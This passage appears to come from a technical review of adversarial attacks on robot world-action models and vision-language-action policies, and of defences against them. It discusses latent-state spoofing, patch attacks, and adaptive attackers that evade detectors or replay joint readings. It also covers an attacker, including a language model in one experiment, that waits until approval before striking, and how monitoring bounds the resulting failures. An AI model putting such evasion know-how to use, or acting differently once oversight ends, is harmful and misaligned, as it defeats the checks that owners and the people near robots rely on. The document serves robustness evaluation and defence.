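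gap closed = 1 − ‖z_attacked − z_target‖ / ‖z_clean − z_target‖

When the target was a different scene, the attack closed 21% of the gap on average. The decoded video still showed the original scene, and all eight attempts failed the check for matching the target, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 31%. When the target was the same scene with a different instruction, the attack closed about half the gap and passed the check in all five attempts, compared with once for random noise. This target was easier because the clean prediction was already close to it (cosine similarity 0.89).

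But an attacker may not need a distant target. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, a planner that pushes a T-shaped block across a table in a simulator. The planner encodes the camera image and a picture of the goal, then searches for the actions whose predicted end result is closest to the goal. The attacker's target was the encoding of the same scene with the block about 17 pixels from its real position.

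To test whether this worked, they trained a separate small network on clean images to read the block's position from the encoding. The attack never used this network, so its readings are an independent measurement. With changes of at most 4 grey levels, the reading was closer to the false position than to the true one in 73% of scenes. With changes of at most 8, this rose to 98%, while random noise of 8 grey levels had the same effect in fewer than 1%. So the finding that steering is hard applies to replacing one kitchen with another, but probably not to moving an object a short way. Such a small move is often sufficient to make a robot fail.

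### What the checkers measured

Chen and colleagues report that the corrupted predictions changed a checker's verdict in 100% of cases from ε = 0.1 upwards. The checker rejects a prediction when its cosine similarity to the clean prediction falls below a threshold. The attack works by lowering that same similarity, so the result follows almost automatically from the table above. At ε = 0.1 the average similarity was 1 − 0.197 = 0.803, and the threshold was 0.9. If the threshold had been 0.8, as it was at ε = 0.2, the average attack at ε = 0.1 would have narrowly passed.

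No working robot could run this checker either, because it needs the clean prediction for comparison, and a robot under attack has only the altered image. The changed verdict also may not be a failure, since the checker is meant to reject bad predictions and did so here.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% is partly by construction, and they report two other measures. One uses an independent checker to identify the task from the predicted future. The checker made no mistakes on clean predictions or with random noise, but erred in 12% of cases under attack. If this test used eight cases, as the related steering test did, 12% is a single error.

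The other measure uses a safety gate that stops the robot when a prediction looks corrupted. When the gate works as intended, it helps an attacker who only wants the robot to stop. In a test with 179 cases, the attack lowered effective task success by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on how many false alarms the gate allowed. Chen and colleagues consider this the most faithful measure of harm to decisions, and it is the study's best evidence that corrupting a prediction can have practical consequences.

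### An ε without a scale

The study compares a policy that survived ε = 0.8 with a planner that failed at ε = 0.01, but it doesn't give the pixel scale for either. These are the limits in grey levels on the three common scales:

| ε | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Divided by a standard deviation of 0.229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 204 | 102 | 47 |
| 1.5 | no limit | 191 | 88 |

The largest ε in the study is 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would allow any change to a pixel, so LingBot-VA's images probably use a wider scale. The planner runs on a different model, which may use another scale. The policy's budget could then be 40 or 160 times the planner's instead of 80. On the third scale, an ε of 0.01 is less than one grey level, so it would allow no change to ordinary 8-bit video.

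The published algorithm keeps the change within ε but has no step that keeps the altered pixel values in the valid range. This hardly matters at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.8 some of the test images may have been ones that no camera could produce.

### The policy that seemed robust

The evidence that LingBot-VA's policy is robust comes from 143 to 190 episodes per condition, spread over the ten long LIBERO tasks:

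| Condition | ε | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 97.8% |
| Attack on the prediction | 0.8 | 96.6% |
| Direct attack on the observation | 1.5 | 94.3% |
| One fixed adversarial pattern | 0.8–1.2 | 83–100% |
| Random noise | 0.8–1.2 | falls to 0% |

The last row casts doubt on the other results. Random noise stopped the robot completely, while the fixed pattern left it mostly working, and Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as more harmless than noise. But an attacker who is allowed ε = 1.5 is also allowed noise of 1.2, so V at 1.5 is close to zero. Under the direct attack the robot still succeeded 94.3% of the time, which is far from the worst case. This is a clear hardness inversion, so the robot's high success rates reflect a weak search as much as a strong policy.

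In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked LingBot-VA much more effectively. They computed one fixed pattern, designed to push one component of the arm's movement towards an extreme value, and added it to every image from every camera. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 4 grey levels. Success fell from 98% to 4% on the long tasks, and from 92–100% to 2–11% on the other three groups.

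An ε of 0.8 allows changes of at least 47 grey levels on any of the three scales. The attacker in the earlier study also knew the weights and could have added the same pattern. If the two copies of LingBot-VA behave alike, V at ε = 0.8 is at most about 4%, even though the measured success rate was 96.6%.

Dai and colleagues also traced how their pattern reached the actions. While the attack was running, they replaced the corrupted predicted frames with clean ones at the point where the action module reads them. This removed 83% of the push towards the extreme value. Restoring the most recent real frames in the same way removed only 2%. Inserting only the corrupted predictions into a clean run reproduced 78% of the push.

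These percentages measure a shift in one part of the action, not failed tasks. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that LingBot-VA's predictions have little influence on what the robot does. More likely, Chen and colleagues corrupted the predictions in directions that hardly affected the actions. Their attack maximised the change in *z*, while Dai and colleagues optimised the action itself and left the search to find how to change it.

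LingBot-VA's training may have helped it tolerate the first kind of corruption. Li, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the video history in half of the training examples so that the model could work out actions from unfinished predictions. To save time, the deployed model stops denoising each predicted frame 60% of the way through. Because it routinely acts on blurry predictions, it might well cope with somewhat blurrier ones.

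The third model in the study, RynnVLA-002, doesn't use its prediction to choose actions. An attack on the prediction left its success rate at 100%, while a direct attack on its actions cut it to zero. The comparison favors the second attack, however, because Chen and colleagues computed it on the target itself, but computed the first on one copy of the model and tried it on another.

### The planner that failed

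*LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a world model that helps a robot policy revise its actions. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The policy then uses those predicted states to revise the sequence, rather than to choose among alternatives.

Chen and colleagues added that step themselves. Every five steps, their planner generates four candidate action sequences, predicts the result of each, scores the results and takes the best. They call the planner "native", but only the revision of actions belongs to the original model. On one task, with 20 episodes per condition, the robot succeeded 11 times (55%) without interference. With interference, the results were:

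| ε | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.03 | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.06 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

At ε = 0.01, the gap between 70% success with noise and 5% under attack is far too large to be due to chance. The robot succeeded in three more episodes with noise than without it, a difference that chance easily explains. At ε = 0.06, it succeeded in 8 episodes with noise, not much below the 11 without it, and still did clearly worse under attack. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' description of ε = 0.06 as a point where noise and attack both make success collapse. The attack's advantage over noise is therefore less confined to tiny budgets than they suggest.

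A single task can't represent the others, as they acknowledge. Huang and colleagues reported success rates from 45% to 88% across the ten long tasks. Those policies learned from only ten demonstrations per task, and with the full training data the average rose from 68.7% to 90.7%. A repeat of the attack could use the better-trained version, which fails less often without an attack.

The larger problem is what made the robot fail. At ε = 0.06, Chen and colleagues ran a test in which the planner could receive one image for scoring the candidates and another for carrying out the choice:

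| Image used for scoring | Image used for acting | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 11 of 20 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0 of 20 |
| Attacked | Clean | 12 of 20 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0 of 20 |

Altering the image for the scoring stage did no harm, even though that stage compares predicted futures, which is what the attacker exploits in the threat model. All the damage came through the stage that produces the movements, which belongs to a policy that gets a new image every five steps. So the result is evidence that this policy is fragile, but hardly evidence that planners are more fragile than policies.

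The attack on scoring may have been harmless because all four candidates come from the same policy and are good enough that it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. An evaluator could test this by picking candidates at random on clean images. If the robot still succeeded in about 55% of episodes, the scoring step would have had little influence on the outcome, and no attack on it could have done much damage.

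The attacked image also affects the movements by two routes, because the policy receives both the image itself and the predicted states that the world model derives from it. Chen and colleagues correctly say that an attacker who can change only the image can't separate these routes, but an evaluator isn't bound by the attacker's limits. In a simulator, the evaluator can give the policy the attacked image with the clean predicted states, and then the clean image with the corrupted states, much as Dai and colleagues did inside LingBot-VA. We can't say how much of LaDi-WM's failure came from the prediction until someone runs that test on it.

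The experiments by Bhosikar and colleagues give better evidence that planners are vulnerable, because LeWorldModel has no separate policy that reads the image. Altering the camera images by up to 4 grey levels reduced success from 87% to 35.3% over 300 episodes, each paired with a clean run. With noise of twice that size, success was 88.3%. Replanning from fresh images didn't protect the planner, because the attacker altered those too.

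Altering only the goal picture, once and in advance, was about as damaging, with success at 32.3%. The predictions remained accurate, but the planner compared them with the wrong goal. A threat model for a planner should therefore list the goal picture as a separate entry point.

The damage also depends on the task. On a cube-moving task, the same kind of attack at 8 grey levels cut success only from 70% to 53.2%, even though it changed the encoding almost completely. In 73% of those episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start.

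### The detector and the attacker who knows about it

Chen and colleagues also propose a way to detect corrupted predictions. LingBot-VA generates a future by starting from noise and correcting it in steps. The detector measures how large a correction the model would still make to a nearly finished prediction. This correction is larger for a corrupted future than for a natural-looking one.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the detector's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked prediction higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. In a test on eight tasks, the detector reached 0.89 at ε = 0.1 and 1.00 at ε = 0.2. The safety gate, which also relies on this kind of correction, reached 1.00 in a pilot with three cases but only 0.771 with 179. The detector's perfect score could also fall in a larger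 test.

The study then gives the attacker knowledge of the detector. The attacker now tries to corrupt the prediction and keep the detector's score low at the same time, with a weight λ that sets the importance of the second aim:

| λ | Corruption | Share of corruption kept | Detector score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 0.562 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.407 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.345 | 0.31 |
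| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.337 | 0.06 |

At λ = 2, the detector did worse than guessing and the attack kept more than half of its corruption, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker can evade detection only by giving up corruption. The remaining corruption, 0.156, is more than the 0.135 on which the headline figure of 60 times random noise is based.

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate attacked predictions as more natural than clean ones, so a better detector might also flag unusually low scores. The attacker could respond by aiming for the average clean score of 0.369, which lies between the scores for λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. Interpolating between those rows suggests that about two-thirds of the corruption would remain. Whether that is enough to harm a planner is unknown, because the study included no closed-loop episodes with this attacker.

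Bhosikar and colleagues' attack aims for the encoding of an ordinary scene with the block in the wrong place, so it doesn't fit the assumption behind the detector that a harmful prediction must look unnatural. LeWorldModel has its own monitor, which compares each new image with the model's prediction of it. The monitor caught every isolated false image. When the attacker altered all the images consistently, by up to 4 grey levels, the monitor caught 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It can't catch a false goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal.

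An attacker who only wants the task to fail can also leave the prediction mostly unchanged, as Li and colleagues showed in *BadWAM*. When Dai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on one version of Fast-WAM, their attack moved the robot's hand an average of 13.3 cm from where it should have been after one batch of actions. The predicted video showed only 14% of the resulting change in the scene.

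### The threat model with its missing entries

The published table leaves out several things that affect these results. An evaluator who wanted to repeat the planner trial could fill it in like this:

| | Published | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | A WAM and a component that relies on its predictions | LaDi-WM with a planner that picks one of four candidates every five steps. The policy also uses the predictions to revise its actions |
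| **Entry point** | The current camera image | The digital images from every camera, before encoding. The scoring and acting steps receive the same altered images |
| **Knowledge** | The WAM's weights, including the encoder | Also the policy's weights, the instruction, the arm's state and the scoring rule, but not the random numbers that generate the candidates |
| **Size of change** | ε | 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, in valid 8-bit images |
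| **Duration and computing** | Not stated | Every planning step, with a fixed number of gradient steps and a time limit for each image |
| **Exclusions** | Weights, the component's internals, the true future | Changes to the weights, the instruction, the joint readings, the movement commands or any physical object |
| **Goal** | Corrupt the prediction or steer it | Make the task fail. Corrupting the prediction is one way to do it |
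| **Harm** | Changed decisions and diverging predictions | Task failure, then how often the planner picks a candidate that does worse |

The knowledge entry is longer because the attacker has to compute the predictions. These depend on the candidate actions, which the policy produces from the instruction and the arm's state. The evaluator also has to drop the rule that the attacker can't see inside the component that relies on the prediction, because anyone who has the WAM's weights can inspect a detector built from them, and the study's own test of a knowledgeable attacker breaks the rule.

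Whether the attack is possible outside a simulator depends on the time limit. Bhosikar and colleagues report that their attack takes about half a second of computing per image, but Chen and colleagues give neither a time nor a number of gradient steps for theirs. If the arm carried out 20 actions per second and the planner replanned every five actions, the attacker would have at most a quarter of a second.

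The completed threat model also needs a reason why this attacker alters images instead of sending false movement commands. One possible reason is that the arm accepts only signed commands, but the planner accepts unsigned images.

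## Testing a defence against the stated attacker

A defence may be a detector that raises an alarm, a filter that cleans up images, or extra training for the policy. In each case, a claim that the defence works is a claim about V(G) for the defended robot, where G is the set of strategies that the threat model permits. The claim also applies to any attacker whose strategies all lie within G, but an attacker who can use a strategy outside G may defeat the defence completely without contradicting the claim.

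A defence can also give the attacker new options. An attacker could halt work by triggering a detector that stops the arm, or tamper with the stored camera calibration file that a detector relies on. The evaluator should therefore review the threat model again for the defended robot.

### An order of work

Li and colleagues, in their survey of VLA safety, found that researchers have mostly tested defences against a fixed catalogue of attacks. That is a sensible start, but an evaluator should go further, in this order:

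1. **Rerun the original attacks** with and without the defence, on the same tasks. If an attack does little harm to the undefended robot, surviving it proves nothing.
2. **Let the attacker know the defence.** This adaptive attacker tries to cause failure and get past the defence at the same time, with at least as much computing time as before.
3. **Widen one ability at a time**, for instance by adding a second camera and then the joint readings. If the evaluator adds both together and the robot fails, they can't tell which one mattered.

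At every stage, the evaluator should also report task success without an attack. If the defence is a detector, the evaluator should report its false alarm rate too, because a detector that always raises the alarm catches every attack.

### Checking camera images against joint readings

A robot arm measures its joint angles with sensors that don't depend on the camera. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use these readings to check what the policy sees. Their defence has four steps:

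1. From the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration, it calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image.
2. It divides the image into small squares and compares the policy's internal features for each square with those typical of robot parts and of background. This gives the place where the policy seems to perceive the arm.
3. It measures the mismatch between the two places and raises an alarm if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.
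4. After an alarm, it hides the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, one after another, until the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a limit.

The idea works because patches that transfer between tasks tend to disturb the policy's perception of its own arm. The policy mistakes some patches for a second arm, and others keep it from detecting the real one.

Wang, Xu and Li prepared their patches on the Spatial tasks and used them unchanged on all four groups. The table gives success rates for one patch, VLA-Hijack, each measured over 100 episodes.

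| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, patch, no defence | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, patch, defence | 64% | 73% | 70% | 42% |
| OpenVLA, no patch, no defence | 78% | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| OpenVLA, no patch, defence | 79% | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| π0, patch, no defence | 12% | 25% | 40% | 8% |
| π0, patch, defence | 84% | 97% | 94% | 82% |

The defence restored OpenVLA's normal success rate on the Object and Goal tasks, but left it 14 points below normal on the Spatial tasks and 11 points below on the Long tasks. Results for the other patches on OpenVLA were similar. Some patches hardly affected π0 even without the defence. Under one of them, π0's success rate on the Goal tasks was 94% both with and without the defence, so that result doesn't show whether the defence works.

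The defence also helped on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

False alarms averaged 1.7% of clean images for OpenVLA and 0.9% for π0. If they occurred independently, a rate of 1.7% would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of episodes with 30 replanning steps. Clean task success barely changed because the defence only hides a few squares when the alarm goes off. False alarms would be a much bigger problem if each one stopped the arm.

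Ordinary changes could also raise the false-alarm rate. The detector still separated attacked from clean images well under new lighting and backgrounds, but the study doesn't report how often its fixed threshold gave false alarms in those conditions. The detector does tend to treat a 5-degree turn of the camera as an attack, and it distinguished the shifted view from the normal one with an AUC of about 0.95. This helps to catch a camera that has been bumped, but a visitor could also turn the camera to set off the alarm on purpose.

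### Which attackers the joint check has faced

Wang, Xu and Li tested two adaptive attacks, both modified versions of UADA. The first was designed to disturb the actions while preserving the features of the real arm. The second assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and was designed to keep the mismatch low, with a weight λ controlling how much that goal counted. At small λ, the patch did damage but the detector caught it. Raising λ made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more damage than random noise.

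This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since both versions build on one attack and the tests covered only OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. The main concern is intermediate values of λ, where a patch might do moderate damage and evade the defence some of the time. An intermediate weight was enough to defeat Chen and colleagues' prediction detector. An evaluator should run whole episodes at those values of λ with the defence on and report task success.

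| Attacker's ability | Tested against the joint check? |
|---|---|
| Prepares a patch without knowing the defence | Yes, on two policies and four groups of tasks |
| Knows the defence | Two versions of one attack, one policy, one group of tasks |
| Puts the patch near the arm | Yes, from about one image square away |
| Puts the patch on the gripper itself | No |
| Disguises an object but leaves the view of the arm alone | No; Wang, Xu and Li name this as a limitation |
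| Alters the joint readings | No; the defence trusts them |

A patch on the gripper is worth testing because the defence treats robot-like features there as normal, and its last step never hides squares where it predicts the arm will be. The small gripper sticker in *DRIFT* is one such attack.

None of the attackers could alter the joint readings. Many patch studies also exclude this ability, including *Beyond Patch Removal* and work by Han and colleagues. That is reasonable for a visitor who can only place a sticker, but not for every intruder in a robot's software, because images and joint data may share one messaging system, as on the Unitree G1. An intruder who recorded both and later replayed them together should pass the defence's check, because the images and readings would agree.

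Li and colleagues recommend comparing sensors because it is harder for an attacker to falsify several of them consistently. How much harder depends on whether the sensors' readings reach the computer by separate routes. The warehouse's network intruder can't alter the joint readings, so this defence would suit that threat model. It would not detect a visitor who stacks a heavy box on a light one, since the camera would show the arm exactly where it should be.

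### A guard tested only on fixed patches

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, attack world-action models through the connection between image features and actions. In each layer, the part of the network that generates actions reads from the image features. "Keys" determine where in the image it reads, and "values" determine what information it gets. Patches aimed at selected layers cut Fast-WAM's success rate on the long LIBERO tasks from 92.4% to 0%, but LingBot-VA still succeeded 87.2% of the time and Cosmos Policy 89.2%.

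The PASA-KV Guard defence weakens any part of the image that draws unusually strong attention or makes an unusually large contribution to the actions. It sets its limits from clean runs and can protect all 30 layers or a few chosen ones.

| Fast-WAM | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.5% | 1.3% |
| Guard in all 30 layers | 53.0% | 49.7% |
| Guard in 5 layers | 93.5% | 87.5% |

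Installing the Guard in all layers raises the robot's success rate under attack from about 1% to 50%, but the robot then fails nearly half its episodes when nobody is attacking. On these figures, installing it would raise the robot's overall success rate only if attackers were present in more than about 46% of episodes.

The five-layer version has no such drawback, but Wu and colleagues say that they evaluated the Guard against "fixed, non-adaptive patches", a weaker test than the joint check received. The Guard's rule is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker with the weights could compute gradients through it and prepare a new patch against the protected model.

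The attacker could also concentrate on the 25 unprotected layers. This may not defeat the Guard, which already withstood fixed patches aimed at some of them. But the choice of target can matter a lot. With the same training budget, a patch aimed only at the keys in layer 20 of the undefended model cut success to 0%, while one aimed at both keys and values left it at 91.5%. An adaptive test with a single objective could therefore miss a highly effective attack.

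### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the policy itself. An attack algorithm alters each training example within a limit ε, and the network learns to give the right output anyway. Its weights θ approximately solve

minimise over θ: the average over i of max { L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its correct output, f_θ the network and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

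Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found that this kind of training can make a robot worse at its ordinary job. Their robot followed a person around, using one network to read gestures from a camera and another to steer by a laser scanner. They distinguished three kinds of error:

- A transient error is an isolated wrong output among correct ones, which might make the robot jerk.
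- A systematic error affects every input, like a constant pull to one side.
- A conditional error appears only in certain situations.

They also proved, under assumptions about how networks generalise, that training a network to be safe in a protected set of situations tends to leave larger errors outside that set. In their trials, the best-performing robots had ordinary training, although adversarial patterns could make them crash. Robots with a guarantee against such crashes did significantly worse in real use, and their performance depended mainly on how strict the guarantee was.

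A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks and newer training methods (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022). They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude. In simulated driving, most conventionally trained models completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road, but no model trained against the larger perturbations could drive safely.

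One of their results is more hopeful than that conclusion. On the gesture task, an advanced form of adversarial training made their largest model much more robust without measurably reducing its accuracy on new images. That accuracy was 85.9% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training, while accuracy under attack, measured on a separate set of images, rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. A smaller, conventionally trained model was still the most accurate on new images, at 94.1%.

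Current work on VLAs starts from much larger pretrained models and usually retrains only part of them. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to stop a patch from drawing the policy's attention away from the task. Their own patch attack made the original policy fail every LIBERO episode. The retrained policy failed 28.6% of episodes on average, ranging from 14.2% to 56.8% across the four task groups. On a real arm, with 100 trials per condition, success under attack rose from 23% to 65%. They report that clean performance held up, and the retrained policy runs as fast as before.

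*Beyond Patch Removal* compared several kinds of training for OpenVLA-OFT on the long LIBERO tasks. The experimenters started from moments when removing the patch would still have let the episode succeed. They left the patch in view and switched to the retrained policy either 0.4 or 2 seconds after the patch began to affect the actions.

| Training | Success, switch after 0.4 s | Success, switch after 2 s | Success without attack |
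|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary image variations | 7.7% | 7.7% | 91.1% |
| Images with adversarial patches | 48.7% | 21.8% | 90.0% |

Ordinary image variations didn't help. Training with adversarial patches helped a good deal if the switch came early, so a detector that takes two seconds to respond would lose much of this benefit. The clean results come from only 30 episodes per trained model and could hide a loss of several points.

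These results are much better than those of 2021, although the tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. The test patches in *Beyond Patch Removal* were not used in retraining, but they came from the same attack method as the training patches. An evaluator should also let the attacker prepare a new patch using the retrained policy's weights.

### From one frame to a whole episode

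Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of a list of attacks. *CertVLA* assumes an attacker limited to a patch of bounded size. It uses a set of masks that each blank out part of the image, arranged so that any permitted patch is completely covered by at least one mask.

The defence applies one mask and records the policy's action. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks that the action stays within a tolerance. One of these second masks must cover the patch, wherever it is, so an action that passes every check is close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch erased. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

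A proof for one image covers only the action the robot takes now. That action changes the scene, so the robot needs a new proof for the next image. If each of 30 replanning steps had a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others, all 30 would pass in only 74% of episodes. One unprotected step may be enough for the attacker if it comes during the grasp. Small permitted deviations can also add up, which is why Li and colleagues argue that certificates must cover whole trajectories.

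*CertVLA* certifies an episode only if every replanning step passes. The proof covers only the robot's actions. To conclude that the task succeeds, *CertVLA* also has to assume that any episode made up entirely of certified actions completes the task. The paper states this assumption and supports it with tests on randomly masked images, but doesn't prove it.

| Policy, under patch attack | Success with the defence | Success and every step certified |
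|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenVLA, retrained for masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% |

The last column is not a lower bound on V(G), because the defence issues its certificates while the robot is running, for the images it receives under the attack being tested. A different patch might cause more steps to fail the check, which would lower the certified share. The certificates are still useful because the owner can make the arm slow down or stop whenever a step fails. On a real arm running π0.5, success was 90% without a patch, 40% with one and 60% with the defence, and 30% of trials were both successful and fully certified. Each figure comes from ten trials.

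The defence also needs a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, each replanning step takes at least 66 runs of the policy and can take more than 4,000. If the warehouse policy needs 0.1 seconds per run, 66 runs in sequence take 6.6 seconds, but the arm replans every 0.4 seconds. The owner would need a lot of parallel hardware or a slower arm.

The guarantee also applies only within its threat model. It does not cover an attacker who changes the joint readings, or the network intruder, who can replace the whole overhead image.

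### An attacker who waits for approval

All these tests rely on the evaluator playing the attacker. Even if the robot rarely fails during a month in the warehouse, its owner can't rule out an attacker who does nothing until the robot is approved and strikes afterwards, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves.

While the attacker does nothing, the robot's results have exactly the same distribution as those of a robot that nobody is attacking. No statistical test can tell the two apart, so a test that usually approves unattacked robots must approve this one equally often. Let H be the number of unmonitored episodes after approval, p the normal failure rate, v the failure rate under attack, and 1 − γ the lowest acceptable chance of approving an unattacked robot. The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra failures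 of at least

H (v − p)(1 − γ)

Suppose the warehouse arm fails 3% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack, and an unattacked arm has a 95% chance of approval. Over the next 1,000 episodes, the attacker can cause 1,000 × 0.57 × 0.95, or about 540, extra failures on average. A longer trial doesn't reduce this number if the chance of approval stays the same.

The result holds only if the attacker can tell when approval happens and keeps their access afterwards, and the owner stops checking and never withdraws approval. Past trials would support a prediction about behaviour after approval if the attacker had to keep behaving the same way, but the owner usually can't ensure that. Keeping the approval date secret may not work either. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model playing the attacker saw only noisy hints about whether the trial had ended. On average, it put the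 probability that approval had already happened at 7% during the trial and 74% afterwards.

The owner can restore a guarantee by removing the attacker's access or by continuing to monitor the robot. For monitoring, Singh assumes trustworthy records of every outcome and a rule that permanently stops the robot once failures become too frequent. With a suitable rule, the number of failures above a reference rate p₀ can never exceed

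√( ½H (ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)) ) + 1

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm over the whole period. For 1,000 episodes, a reference rate of 3% and α of 5%, this is about 96, compared with 540 without monitoring. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the rule and watches the monitor. But it counts failures without preventing any particular one, so a single fatal accident could happen before the alarm.

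Singh tested the waiting strategy on simulated robots with movements planned by language models. In one campaign, a deliberately lax rule approved the system after three trials, and the plans then brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes. In a separate test with software agents, monitoring cut security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. Part of that drop came from stopping the agents early, after about 12 tasks on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from 50% to 31%. Singh didn't test VLAs, though the proof doesn't depend on the type of policy.

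In the warehouse, a barcode scanner at the packing station could record whether each item reached the right box. The scanner would have to be on a separate network from the overhead camera, because an intruder who could also falsify the scanner's records could hide the failures that the monitor counts.
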